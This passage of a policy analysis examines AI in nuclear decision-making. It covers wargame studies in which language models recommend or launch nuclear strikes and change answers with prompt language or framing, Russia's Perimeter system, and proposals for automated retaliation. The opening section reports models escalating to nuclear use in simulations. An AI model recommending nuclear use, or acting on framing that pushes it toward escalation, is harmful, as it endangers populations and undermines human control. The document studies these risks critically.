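| Payne, no deadline | Play a head of state | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play a head of state | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Advise a state that can win without risk by launching | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

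Payne's percentages cover whole games, while the others cover single answers. Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and they differ enormously. Touchent's game was designed to make launching the best move, while most of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios left room for other choices, so no single percentage describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

Changes that should be irrelevant also affect what models do. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, but it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the prompt was in English, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese lowered it to 37 percent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*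 (Shrivastava et al., 2024) had already found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the randomness built into most models did.

Newer models are sensitive to framing too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, through a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation meant steps such as economic pressure and military posturing, so the results are weak evidence about nuclear use. But they suggest that whoever writes a military system's instructions could make the same model more or less aggressive.

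Jensen and colleagues also found that, averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of recommendations for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. They do not call this gap bias, because real doctrines differ and some states do threaten early nuclear use.

### From playing a president to briefing one

In Payne's games, a model acts as a head of state. A staff officer would more likely ask a model to summarize reports or draft options for people to review. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is somewhat closer to staff work, but the models still had to pick a course of action from a fixed list. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. None of these experiments tested whether a model's summary or recommendation would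 change a president's decision.

These results therefore support the narrowest launch pledge, but that support is not very useful. A model whose choice depends on the language it reasons in, or on how a deadline is described, should not control nuclear weapons, but Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting one do so. His results would matter more to a government considering automatic retaliation, although the systems people propose for that need not contain a language model.

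The findings are more useful for the wider promise of human control over the steps that inform a decision. In the benchmark, the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. All five runs of the same escalation question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases (42 percent for DeepSeek's model), some runs recommended a nuclear option while others did not. An officer who asked once and put the answer in a briefing would not know that a second run might have added or removed a nuclear threat. Asking repeatedly and showing the president the range of answers would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers can be bad too. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

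The games are also relevant to Robert Peters's proposal to use AI to forecast an enemy's reactions. Payne's models often predicted each other's moves fairly well, but their predictions failed badly when GPT-5.2 changed its behavior near a deadline. Just before two games ended in all-out nuclear war, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, noting that it often did less than it threatened. These forecasts were about other models, so they don't show how well a model would predict a human leader. But a president would most need an accurate forecast when a rival who has backed down several times faces certain defeat.

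## Russia's Perimeter system and the meaning of human control

A state can take people out of a nuclear launch decision without a language model. Soviet engineers designed a way to do it decades ago with radio links, blast detectors and fixed rules. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Chris McGuire says that Russia is the only country with an automated system for nuclear decisions, referring to Perimeter. Whether Perimeter is automated depends on what a few officers in a bunker have to do, and the best accounts disagree about that.

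### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet government commission recommended that the country plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), a working paper by Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes what followed. The strategy did not require most missiles to survive. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected to keep only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers, which could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. For the strategy to work, someone had to be able to send the surviving launchers the order to fire.

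The Soviet Union kept launch authority at the very top. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, points out that an attack on the leaders and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation. The Soviet Union therefore built reserve command posts and backup communication channels, including Perimeter.

According to Podvig, the designers also wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

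### From the leaders to the missiles

In peacetime, the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order until the leaders issued a "preliminary command", which connected the command posts to the missiles. If the warning system reported an attack, a duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from their briefcases. In a serious crisis, they could also send it before any warning. Podvig stresses that this command is not a launch order, so the threshold for issuing it is "not prohibitively high".

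The leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before deciding whether to retaliate. If they died first, a reserve command post could take over. The 2001 chapter lists three conditions that must all hold before a command post can order retaliation by itself, using its own codes:

- The supreme commander, who is the country's leader, has authorized this kind of strike in advance.
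- Equipment confirms that the post has lost contact with him.
- Detectors have recorded nuclear explosions inside the country.

The detectors measure ground tremors, light and air pressure, according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a secondary history.

The order then goes to command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a buried low-frequency antenna that can reach rockets up to 600 miles away, in silos or on mobile launchers. These rockets record the order and launch themselves. As they fly over the missile fields, they broadcast the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons. The broadcast lasts 20 to 50 minutes, according to the 2001 chapter. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews, and according to Blair, so can missiles on trucks. Submarines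 and bombers can probably receive the order too, directly or through relay stations.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in a test of this chain. Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, worked out what had happened from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials confirmed key details. The General Staff, in a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo toward a test range in Kamchatka. The test showed that the later part of the chain could work without launch crews, but it did not show who would start the chain in a war.

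### What the officers in the bunker do

Blair writes that a small team must be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but that the rest of the system is "totally automated". In his account, the machinery detects the explosions and the loss of contact, then forms the launch order.

Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the operators of the reserve post would have. He uses the name Dead Hand for an arrangement in which the post would issue the order automatically, perhaps with no human in the loop. Soviet documents suggest that officials discussed this in the 1980s. One idea was to switch on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and tell the enemy, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. But the idea did not get enough support, and Podvig concludes from the documents that the system never operated this way, so someone in the chain of command would still have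 had to assess the situation.

The 2001 chapter describes a similar plan with a time limit. Once the leader had activated Perimeter's command station, it would launch the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a certain period. This nominally put a human on the loop, though the person who could cancel the launch might be the leader whose death the system was designed for. Soviet officials rejected the plan because they saw a chance that nobody could stop the process once it had begun. "By all indications", according to the chapter, they never deployed Perimeter in this form. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) also describes a fully automatic version that the leadership rejected in favor of one with officers in a bunker.

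The accounts also differ about who these officers are and where they are stationed. Beudot describes three duty officers beneath the Ural Mountains, whereas Blair places the radio bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles south of Moscow, though these could be different posts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Perimeter would automatically delegate launch authority to a "lower-level official". Beudot is the least reliable of the four on technical points. He says the command rockets rise only thirty miles, but a rocket that climbed no higher would fall back to earth within a few minutes and could not broadcast for long.

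Blair and Podvig disagree less than the phrase "totally automated" suggests, because both describe people at the post. They differ over whether those people make a judgment or only carry out steps. If a launch can't happen without those steps, the team could presumably stop it by refusing to perform them, even if its instructions gave it no such choice.

Podvig has better evidence that the automatic version never went into service, since he cites Soviet documents and Blair relied on interviews. But documents from the 1980s cannot rule out a later change. The 2001 chapter itself suggests that the Soviet Union may have reserved a guaranteed-launch function for a deep command center under Yamantau Mountain in the Urals. The agreement between the accounts is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because they share some sources. According to the chapter's notes, there is "almost no information"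 about Russian nuclear command, and the most complete public description is a 1995 book by Blair. The notes also cite work by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on the command system. Podvig's 2025 paper and Hoffman's book rely on Yarynich too.

### Its present state

In December 2011, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In November 2020, Vladimir Putin, speaking about nuclear command and control in general, urged officials to keep upgrading the systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today" (The Moscow Times, 2020). Podvig says today's procedures may differ in some respects from Soviet ones, but thinks the basic operations are probably the same because the main reasons for them have not changed.

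There is no public sign that Perimeter uses AI. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as a "hard-coded and rules-based" system and contrast it with machine learning. A pledge that covers only AI would therefore not cover it. Russia's December 2024 comment to the United Nations, for example, concerned weapons and equipment "with AI technologies". The comment might apply if Russia added a trained model to interpret data from the detectors, although the officers' task could stay the same.

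### The argument that Perimeter lets leaders wait

Perimeter may make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who expects to die within minutes and lose any chance of retaliating has a strong reason to fire as soon as sensors report an attack. If he can authorize a bunker crew to retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. The 2001 chapter gives this as a purpose of the original automatic plan, which was supposed to guarantee retaliation while letting leaders cancel it after a false signal. Yarynich defended Perimeter similarly in Thompson's article, saying it was meant to cool down hotheads by assuring them of revenge.

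It is hard to tell how much difference this made. The 2001 chapter treats launch on warning as one of the main Soviet options, so a reason to wait would have been valuable. Podvig wrote in 2025 that it was not the primary option. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far outside its borders and could not detect incoming missiles early enough for a true launch on warning. If he is right, Soviet leaders already had good reasons to wait.

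Russia has kept the option of launching on warning despite having Perimeter. Since 2020, its published doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia receives "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig suggests that this language may be partly meant to make an attacker uncertain, and that it does not prove Russia prefers to launch on warning.

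The benefit also does not depend on automation. A leader could wait just as calmly if he trusted a general in a bunker to receive the authority and decide, as long as the general's orders could still get through. The benefit does not depend on publicity either, because only the country's own leaders have to know about the arrangement. The arrangement can discourage an attack on the leadership only if the enemy knows about it, but according to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its command procedures to the United States.

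### Perimeter under each pledge

The table compares three versions of Perimeter with Russia's own statements on human control and with other texts that Russia has not accepted and is not obliged to follow. In the first version, the officers assess the situation and may refuse to launch. In the second, they must carry out fixed steps once the conditions are met. The third is the automatic version that Soviet leaders rejected. No government has explained how its pledge would apply to such a system, so the answers in the table are based only on the wording of the texts.

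| Would the text allow it? | Officers assess and may refuse | Officers carry out fixed steps | Nobody acts after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Only if the leader's earlier approval is enough | Only if the leader's earlier approval is enough | Only if the leader's earlier approval is enough |
| France, UK and US, August 2022 | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Only if activation is the decision | Only if activation is the decision |
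| Section 1638, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |

An officer in a bunker cannot provide the "political control" that Britain promises. That promise would therefore be met only if a leader's approval still counts as control after the leader has died.

The 2022 allied formula is hard to apply to both the start and the end of the process. Officers learn from detectors whether an attack has taken place, which is surely critical to "informing" a decision. The command rockets and silo missiles then launch without crews, which is part of "executing" it. An officer who starts the process is involved in both, but may have no way to check the detectors or stop the missiles.

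Section 1638 requires "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, and a team performing mechanical procedures meets that requirement. Pranay Vaddi reads the section as stricter than the earlier American texts. He thinks it implies that if a president has delegated a decision to a theater commander, that commander has to be in the loop when forces carry it out. An automatic version of Perimeter would not meet the requirement under his reading. The UN resolution would cover Perimeter even if the system used no AI, because the resolution demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems in general.

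In McGuire's view, only the first decision to use nuclear weapons has to be human. This could exempt Perimeter, which is supposed to act after an enemy has already used them. But Perimeter's launch order might be Russia's first use of nuclear weapons in that war. A government that applied McGuire's exception could automate retaliation, the part of nuclear war that states have most often considered automating.

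Even an officer with full authority might have little real control. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, perhaps an accident, could meet both technical conditions by setting off the detectors and cutting contact with the leadership. If the leaders had authorized retaliation earlier in a crisis, all three conditions would hold without a large attack. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile or explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. An officer cut off from them would find it much harder to make that judgment, and a team following fixed steps would not get to make it at all. In 1983, by contrast, Stanislav Petrov could at least report his doubts to a superior.

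The machinery also limits the officers, who cannot order a launch in peacetime because the links are not connected and the conditions for launch are not met. These automatic checks protect human control by stopping a rogue or frightened officer from acting without authority.

### Whether a leader can decide in advance

If the leader authorizes retaliation and then dies, he arguably made the decision himself. He knew what the system would do and under which conditions, and he could have refused to activate it. People similarly make binding choices about what should happen after their death when they write a will.

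The argument is convincing only if the leader knew that he was making the final choice. The accounts describe this step differently. In the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander gives a specific authorization for this type of strike, probably together with the preliminary command. In Podvig's 2025 paper, the preliminary command itself empowers the reserve post. If the second version is correct, a leader could activate the post mainly to prepare his forces and keep his options open, which would be hard to call a decision to fight a nuclear war.

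He would also be deciding without knowing how many missiles were coming, what they would hit or whether the enemy had launched them deliberately. If officers can assess the situation later, his authorization is better understood as pre-delegation, because he has chosen who may make the launch decision. In the automatic version, nobody else would decide, so activating the system would have to count as his launch decision, even though he did it before the attack.

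Britain has a more direct way to decide in advance. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving the decision to the commander. A prime minister who orders retaliation has made a deliberate choice about this exact case, but one who leaves the decision to the commander has pre-delegated it, which is harder to defend as "political control".

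Blair sees a close American parallel to Perimeter, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people holding launch authority. He writes that US commanders could order retaliation under similar conditions, when there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil and they had lost contact with national leaders. He dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumes they were still in effect in 1993. Lewis and Tertrais give a shorter period for combatant commanders' broad authority, ending in 1968. Blair urged the United States to revoke any pre-delegation that would allow a launch without civilian leaders' explicit permission.

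Most launch pledges would allow the American arrangement. A general who hears reports from several bases and has staff to check them may also use more judgment than a team in a sealed bunker. But pre-delegation gives more people the means to start a nuclear war, and a general may misread a broken communication line as the death of the president. Perimeter gives fewer people that authority but relies more on equipment to establish that the leaders are gone. A pledge of only "human control" gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

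### Two readings of Russia's 2026 statement

In its report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia gave human judgment a "decisive role" in nuclear matters. The Arms Control Association quotes the report in machine translation, so any argument based on individual words can only be tentative.

Perimeter can be compatible with this statement. If Podvig is right, several senior people have to agree before the reserve post has any authority, and someone has to assess the situation before the post issues an order. Soviet leaders considered removing that person and decided against it. The ordinary Russian procedure may restrain a leader more than the American procedure does. According to the 2001 chapter, the Russian system cannot transmit a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the warning system. For a first strike, the president and the defense minister would have to order staff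 to generate that signal by hand, which is supposed to stop a president from acting alone. "Decisive role" would fairly describe people's part in both systems.

Critics can answer that the statement would fit the other versions almost as well. Russia could say that the leaders' earlier judgment had been decisive if officers only carried out fixed steps, or even if the system were fully automatic, as long as a person had switched it on. The promise of oversight by the "highest military and political leadership" also fits Perimeter poorly, because the system is designed to work when those leaders may be dead. Russia could reply that the statement describes how it generally runs its nuclear forces, not every moment of a war.

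The first reading more plausibly describes what Russia does, since the available evidence is against a fully automatic system. But the critics are right to fault the wording. A pledge of human control should at least exclude a fully automatic system, which Soviet officials thought too dangerous to deploy, and neither Russia's statement nor the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on clearly does so. Russia could remove much of the doubt about its own system by declaring that the officers at the reserve post are free to refuse, though it has rejected "forms and degree of human involvement" as a term for international agreements.

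## Short warning times and the argument for automatic retaliation

Perimeter was supposed to let Soviet leaders wait out an attack and still retaliate. By contrast, two American specialists have proposed automatic retaliation for the United States because they fear that new weapons will soon leave the president no time to decide. Their case depends on how many minutes an attack leaves and what must be done in that time.

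### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of a Russian attack with land-based missiles. The table compares this timeline with a rough estimate for submarine missiles. The estimate relies on figures from *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018): a 15-minute flight from submarines near the coast, a briefing that may last only 30 seconds, and less than five minutes to launch all the silo missiles after the president's order. The estimate also assumes that officers reach the president within a minute.

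| Step | Land-based missiles (minutes after launch) | Submarine missiles (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are of an attack | 4 | 4 |
| Officers notify the president and call advisers | 4–9 | 4–5 |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 5–5.5 |
| Ground radars detect the missiles | 10–15 | Unknown |
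| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 5.5–10 |
| The president gives the order, crews check it and silo missiles launch | 17–27 | 10–15 |
| The first enemy warheads land | 27–30 | 15 |

The president would have about seven minutes to deliberate in the first case and four and a half in the second. Even the shorter figure may be too high, because the steps after the president's decision take ten minutes rather than five in Blair's 2019 schedule. At that pace, the president would have to order a launch five minutes after the submarines fired, just as his briefing began. A declassified 1975 RAND report (National Security Archive, 2019) put the time from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude at "about seven minutes", between the five- and ten-minute figures.

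Analysts also disagree about how long the president would have to respond to an attack with land-based missiles. The Congressional Research Service estimates less than ten minutes, including the time to absorb information and review options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

The timing of radar confirmation may matter most, because officers during the Cold War recognized false alarms largely by checking a second source. The president would begin deliberating on satellite evidence, and the radars might confirm the attack only two minutes before his deadline.

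The president may also get little help from advisers. Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, calls to an emergency conference often failed to reach key advisers in time, sometimes leaving only the president and the head of Strategic Command on the line. Blair calls the pressure to approve retaliation quickly "jamming" the president.

But this deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos, which cannot move. In Blair's schedule, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have already landed. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study commissioned by Congress, concludes that a president would face strong pressure to launch threatened missiles within minutes only if an enemy fired a massive salvo that seemed likely to disarm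 the United States, which it calls extremely unlikely. After nuclear use in a regional war, the president would probably have hours or days to decide. He could also decline to launch at all. A Carter administration critique in the National Security Archive collection similarly argued that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

### What new weapons would change

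Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, describe hypersonic cruise missiles as still in development and quote a RAND engineer who says one may take six minutes from launch to impact. At five times the speed of sound, about 1.5 kilometers a second, a missile would cover only about 540 kilometers in that time, so a warning this short depends on a launch close to the target.

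Hypersonic gliders launch on long-range missiles and fly at up to about 20 times the speed of sound. At that speed, a 10,000-kilometer flight takes about 28 minutes, so a glider is no faster than an ordinary ballistic missile. Satellites can still detect the launch, but the glider's target can remain unclear until late in the flight, and Chambers and colleagues write that American radars and satellites are poorly placed to track the glider. The president might therefore have the same half hour but worse information. Russia announced in December 2019 that its Avangard glider had entered service.

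Lowther and McGiffin say that stealthy cruise missiles were already in service in 2019. Blair expects that those fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. That would leave no warning for a person or a computer to act on.

Submarines could also fire ballistic missiles on a flatter path to shorten the flight. CIA analysts (1982) saw no Soviet program to do this and thought the missiles of the time would need extensive changes. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and former Soviet missiles could carry out some attacks this way, with flights lasting about as long as bombers need to escape or silo missiles need to launch. Neither source shows that any country adopted the technique.

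Attacks on the command network would mostly degrade the information available rather than shorten missile flight times. Chambers and colleagues report that Russia and China can already disrupt or destroy American warning and communications satellites. They point out that Russia would be most likely to attempt a disarming strike late in a war, when fighting had already damaged the sensors. An automatic retaliation system would depend on those same sensors.

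AI-assisted tracking of submarines is still a forecast. Chambers and colleagues found no credible threat to American submarines on patrol in 2019, and the ChinaTalk conversation describes AI that could make the oceans transparent as a future capability. Mobile land-based missiles are probably easier to find, which is why Chinese writers worry about AI-assisted reconnaissance. A country would have more reason to launch early if an adversary could reliably track either its submarines or its mobile missiles.

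### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy or command to US Air Force officers, argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. The president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this goes further than Perimeter, because the system would itself assess the attack.

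The argument for automatic retaliation is that it would strengthen deterrence. An enemy that wants to strike first without suffering retaliation can try to destroy the weapons, kill the people who can order their use, or give those people too little time to act. Automatic retaliation would defeat the last two plans. It would also address an old weakness in nuclear threats. Retaliation cannot bring back a destroyed country, so an attacker might gamble that the surviving leaders would hesitate, but an automatic system would launch anyway. If knowing this deters the attacker, the system never fires and has saved millions of lives on both sides.

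Lowther and McGiffin consider three other responses to shorter warning times and object to each. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but they argue that this means accepting many American deaths. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they say conflicts with American values. Or it could place missiles near its rivals, so that those countries also had only minutes of warning and might agree to arms control, but Lowther and McGiffin argue that this fails if one rival refuses to negotiate.

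Their objection to the first option is weak because it applies equally to automation. Retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight, so Americans would die in the first strike whether the United States fired back after five minutes or five days. Both options save lives mainly by deterring the attack.

Automation might also save less time than it seems. In Blair's schedule, notifying, briefing and waiting for the president take from minute 4 to about minute 17. A computer that acted on the first satellite report could save about 13 minutes, but it would fire without radar confirmation. If it waited for that confirmation, it would save two to seven minutes. If nobody detected incoming cruise missiles, it would have to wait for explosions, as Perimeter does, and speed would then matter much less.

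It is also unclear how much making retaliation certain would add to deterrence. Suppose an attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from a successful first strike. If it weighed these outcomes rationally, about a 1 percent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it, so raising that chance from 90 to 100 percent would make no difference. Automation would help against an attacker that believed it could almost certainly prevent retaliation. An attacker would find that hard to believe about the United States while its submarines are hidden, but easier to believe about a state with few weapons and exposed leaders. ChinaTalk introduces its conversation with the claim that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

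Lowther and McGiffin are more cautious than their title suggests. They warn that AI has failed many times and has no real nuclear wars to learn from. They think it might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree", and they say they mainly want the problem addressed, whichever solution the United States chooses.

### The trade-off between first strikes and false triggers

An automatic retaliation system can prevent a war by deterring an attack, but it can also start one by firing when no attack has occurred. Lowther and McGiffin do not estimate either probability, but hypothetical figures can illustrate how the two compare.

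Suppose an enemy has a 0.10 percent chance of striking first each year, and automation would cut it to 0.05 percent. Suppose also that a false trigger would cause the same losses as a first strike and that people would never launch by mistake. Automation then reduces the danger only if the yearly chance of a false trigger is below 0.05 percent.

| Yearly chance of a false trigger | Yearly chance of nuclear war with automation | Compared with 0.10% without it |
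|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | Lower |
| 0.05% | 0.10% | The same |
| 0.10% | 0.15% | Half as high again |
| 0.50% | 0.55% | More than five times as high |

A 0.05 percent annual chance of a false trigger means one every 2,000 years on average. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system was at least this reliable, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false trigger. They would have to rely on simulations instead.

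The 0.05 percent threshold rises or falls with the assumptions. People may also launch by mistake, and any human errors that automation removes should count in its favor. If the present system had a 0.02 percent yearly chance of a mistaken launch and automation eliminated it, a false trigger rate of up to 0.07 percent would be acceptable. Experts disagree about how likely people are to launch by mistake. Blair considers the danger of a mistaken launch on false warning "significant", while Chambers and colleagues call the chance of a massive launch against no real threat "extremely low". If a false trigger would do twice as much damage as the first strikes the system prevents, the original threshold falls to 0.025 percent.

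Rivals would also react. If Russia copied the American system and each had a 0.03 percent yearly chance of a false trigger, the combined chance would be about 0.06 percent. The two systems together would then fail the test that each passes alone, unless the second also deterred some attacks. A rival that feared a malfunction might also put its own forces on higher alert, which might keep the chance of a first strike above 0.05 percent.

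Nobody knows the true numbers, so the calculation cannot determine whether a real system would be worth building. But it shows that the benefit and the permissible error are both tiny, and that supporters would have to demonstrate a very low error rate before anyone could observe the benefit.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

A country could also use automation to deter others from responding to its aggression. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) tested this in the survey experiments on the British public and Parliament mentioned earlier. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces that have invaded Estonia.

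In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether Britain should join in defying it.

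| Respondents | Which versions they read | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it make them more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | One | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | One, with milder wording | Yes | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | Both, in random order | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by about 9 points |

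The milder wording left out the sentence about a computer, rather than Putin, making the final decision. In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with about 11 percent for the threat under human control. But between 42 and 47 percent supported defying Putin.

Members of Parliament backed down more often even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

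The first sample also thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with automation, but members of Parliament saw no significant difference. If politicians elsewhere are equally unworried about accidents, fear of a malfunction may do less than one would hope to stop them from automating.

These findings are limited by the respondents' certainty that the system existed, and also because the scenario covered only one country's reaction to one threat. That threat was a Russian one to use nuclear weapons first, which is much harder to believe than a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The experiment therefore provides evidence that automation could help an aggressor a little, but almost no evidence about whether an American Dead Hand would deter a first strike.

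Since the effect depends on what the other side believes, a government could also claim to have a system it never built. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that this would bring the benefits of automation without the risks. The government might have trouble convincing anyone, and if its bluff were discovered, its later threats would be less credible. But they think a threat can work without being fully believed, as long as the other side sees a reasonable chance that it is true.

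The launch pledge has some practical value because automation can deter or intimidate only people who know about it. A government that wanted either effect would have to reveal that a computer would make the launch decision. That would publicly break its promise, even one as narrow as the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on. If the system were a bluff, the promise would still appear broken to everyone else. A government that cared little about its reputation might go ahead anyway.

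### Retaliation without a decision in minutes

O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin within a month, arguing in *Whither Skynet?* that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". The most important alternative to such a system is the submarine force already at sea. Blair writes that American submarines can wait months for orders, and that the two usually ready to launch in the Pacific can fire about 200 warheads. An enemy that destroyed every silo and bomber base would still face retaliation from these submarines.

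However, someone must survive to order retaliation, and the order must get through. US law already sets out who succeeds a president who dies. Blair wants plans for moving the president and his successors quickly to protected command posts. He would also make protecting the command network the top priority in modernizing US nuclear forces, even if that meant buying fewer new weapons. These measures address the danger of a strike on the leadership without having a computer decide whether an attack is real.

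Another response to short warning times is pre-delegation, which gives generals the authority to retaliate in advance of an attack. A general could still refuse, so retaliation would be less certain than with a machine, but an attacker who expects to be destroyed can be deterred without being certain of it. Blair notes that the United States withdrew much of its earlier pre-delegation at the end of the Cold War because it could compromise civilian control.

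Blair's main proposal is to remove the deadline by eliminating silo missiles and launch on warning, and relying on submarines. A president could then wait until an attack was beyond doubt. This would be hard to achieve. President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning and to find ways to give presidents more time, but Blair reported in 2018 that exercises still put presidents under the same pressure to decide quickly.

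Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up the option. They argue that if Russia were confident that American silo missiles would stay in the ground, it could plan to destroy them and might think it could then force the United States to capitulate. Such an attack is riskier when a president with only minutes to think might fire hundreds of weapons. They would reduce the pressure to use the option through better trained advisers, stronger communications and earlier intelligence about preparations for an attack. They also suggest adding more ways to strike without nuclear weapons. They expect little from faster detection, because the missiles' flight time limits how long a president has to decide, and even a perfect sensor would add only a few seconds or minutes.

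This is a serious argument for keeping silo missiles ready, but it does not support automating retaliation. Chambers and colleagues want the president to be able to launch quickly and to remain free not to. They agree with Blair that the submarines would survive, but disagree with him about whether ready silo missiles add enough deterrence to justify the risk of a mistake.

The alternatives are more expensive for a state that has few submarines or none, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to tempt states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike. They recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen the forces that would survive such a strike. But a rival may not want those forces to survive. The rival can still make automation less attractive by threatening the state's leaders less. According to Lowther and McGiffin, the United States did this after it learned about Perimeter,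 by signaling in its nuclear doctrine that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

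## What precise rules would have to say

Russia has objected to most of the terms that a rule on human control could use. In its December 2024 comment to the United Nations, which the Arms Control Association quotes, it objected to "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement", and engineering terms such as reliability and traceability. It argued that international law does not clearly define any of them.

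In October 2025, Su and colleagues at SIPRI, who want rules, found that governments had not fully worked out which actions "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision must stay under human control. In mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists found no government guidance for managing or limiting AI in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Governments have made more progress on precise rules for conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report summarized by Su and colleagues, states think a human operator should have enough information about the weapon and the situation, and should be able to exercise judgment, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission and switch the system off. This list is more useful than an adjective because engineers can test whether an operator has each ability. Only part of it applies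 to nuclear weapons, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A nuclear rule therefore has to give people these powers earlier and specify when they end.

Russia's objection is therefore strong against words like "meaningful" but weaker against a list of acts. A rule that no trained model may check a launch code would have to define "trained model", but whether a program is one depends on how engineers built it, which is easier to settle than whether human control is "meaningful". Russia might still refuse such a rule, since reserving an act for people is arguably a "form" of human involvement. But its own comment describes several ways of exercising control, which shows that it can be specific in its own wording.

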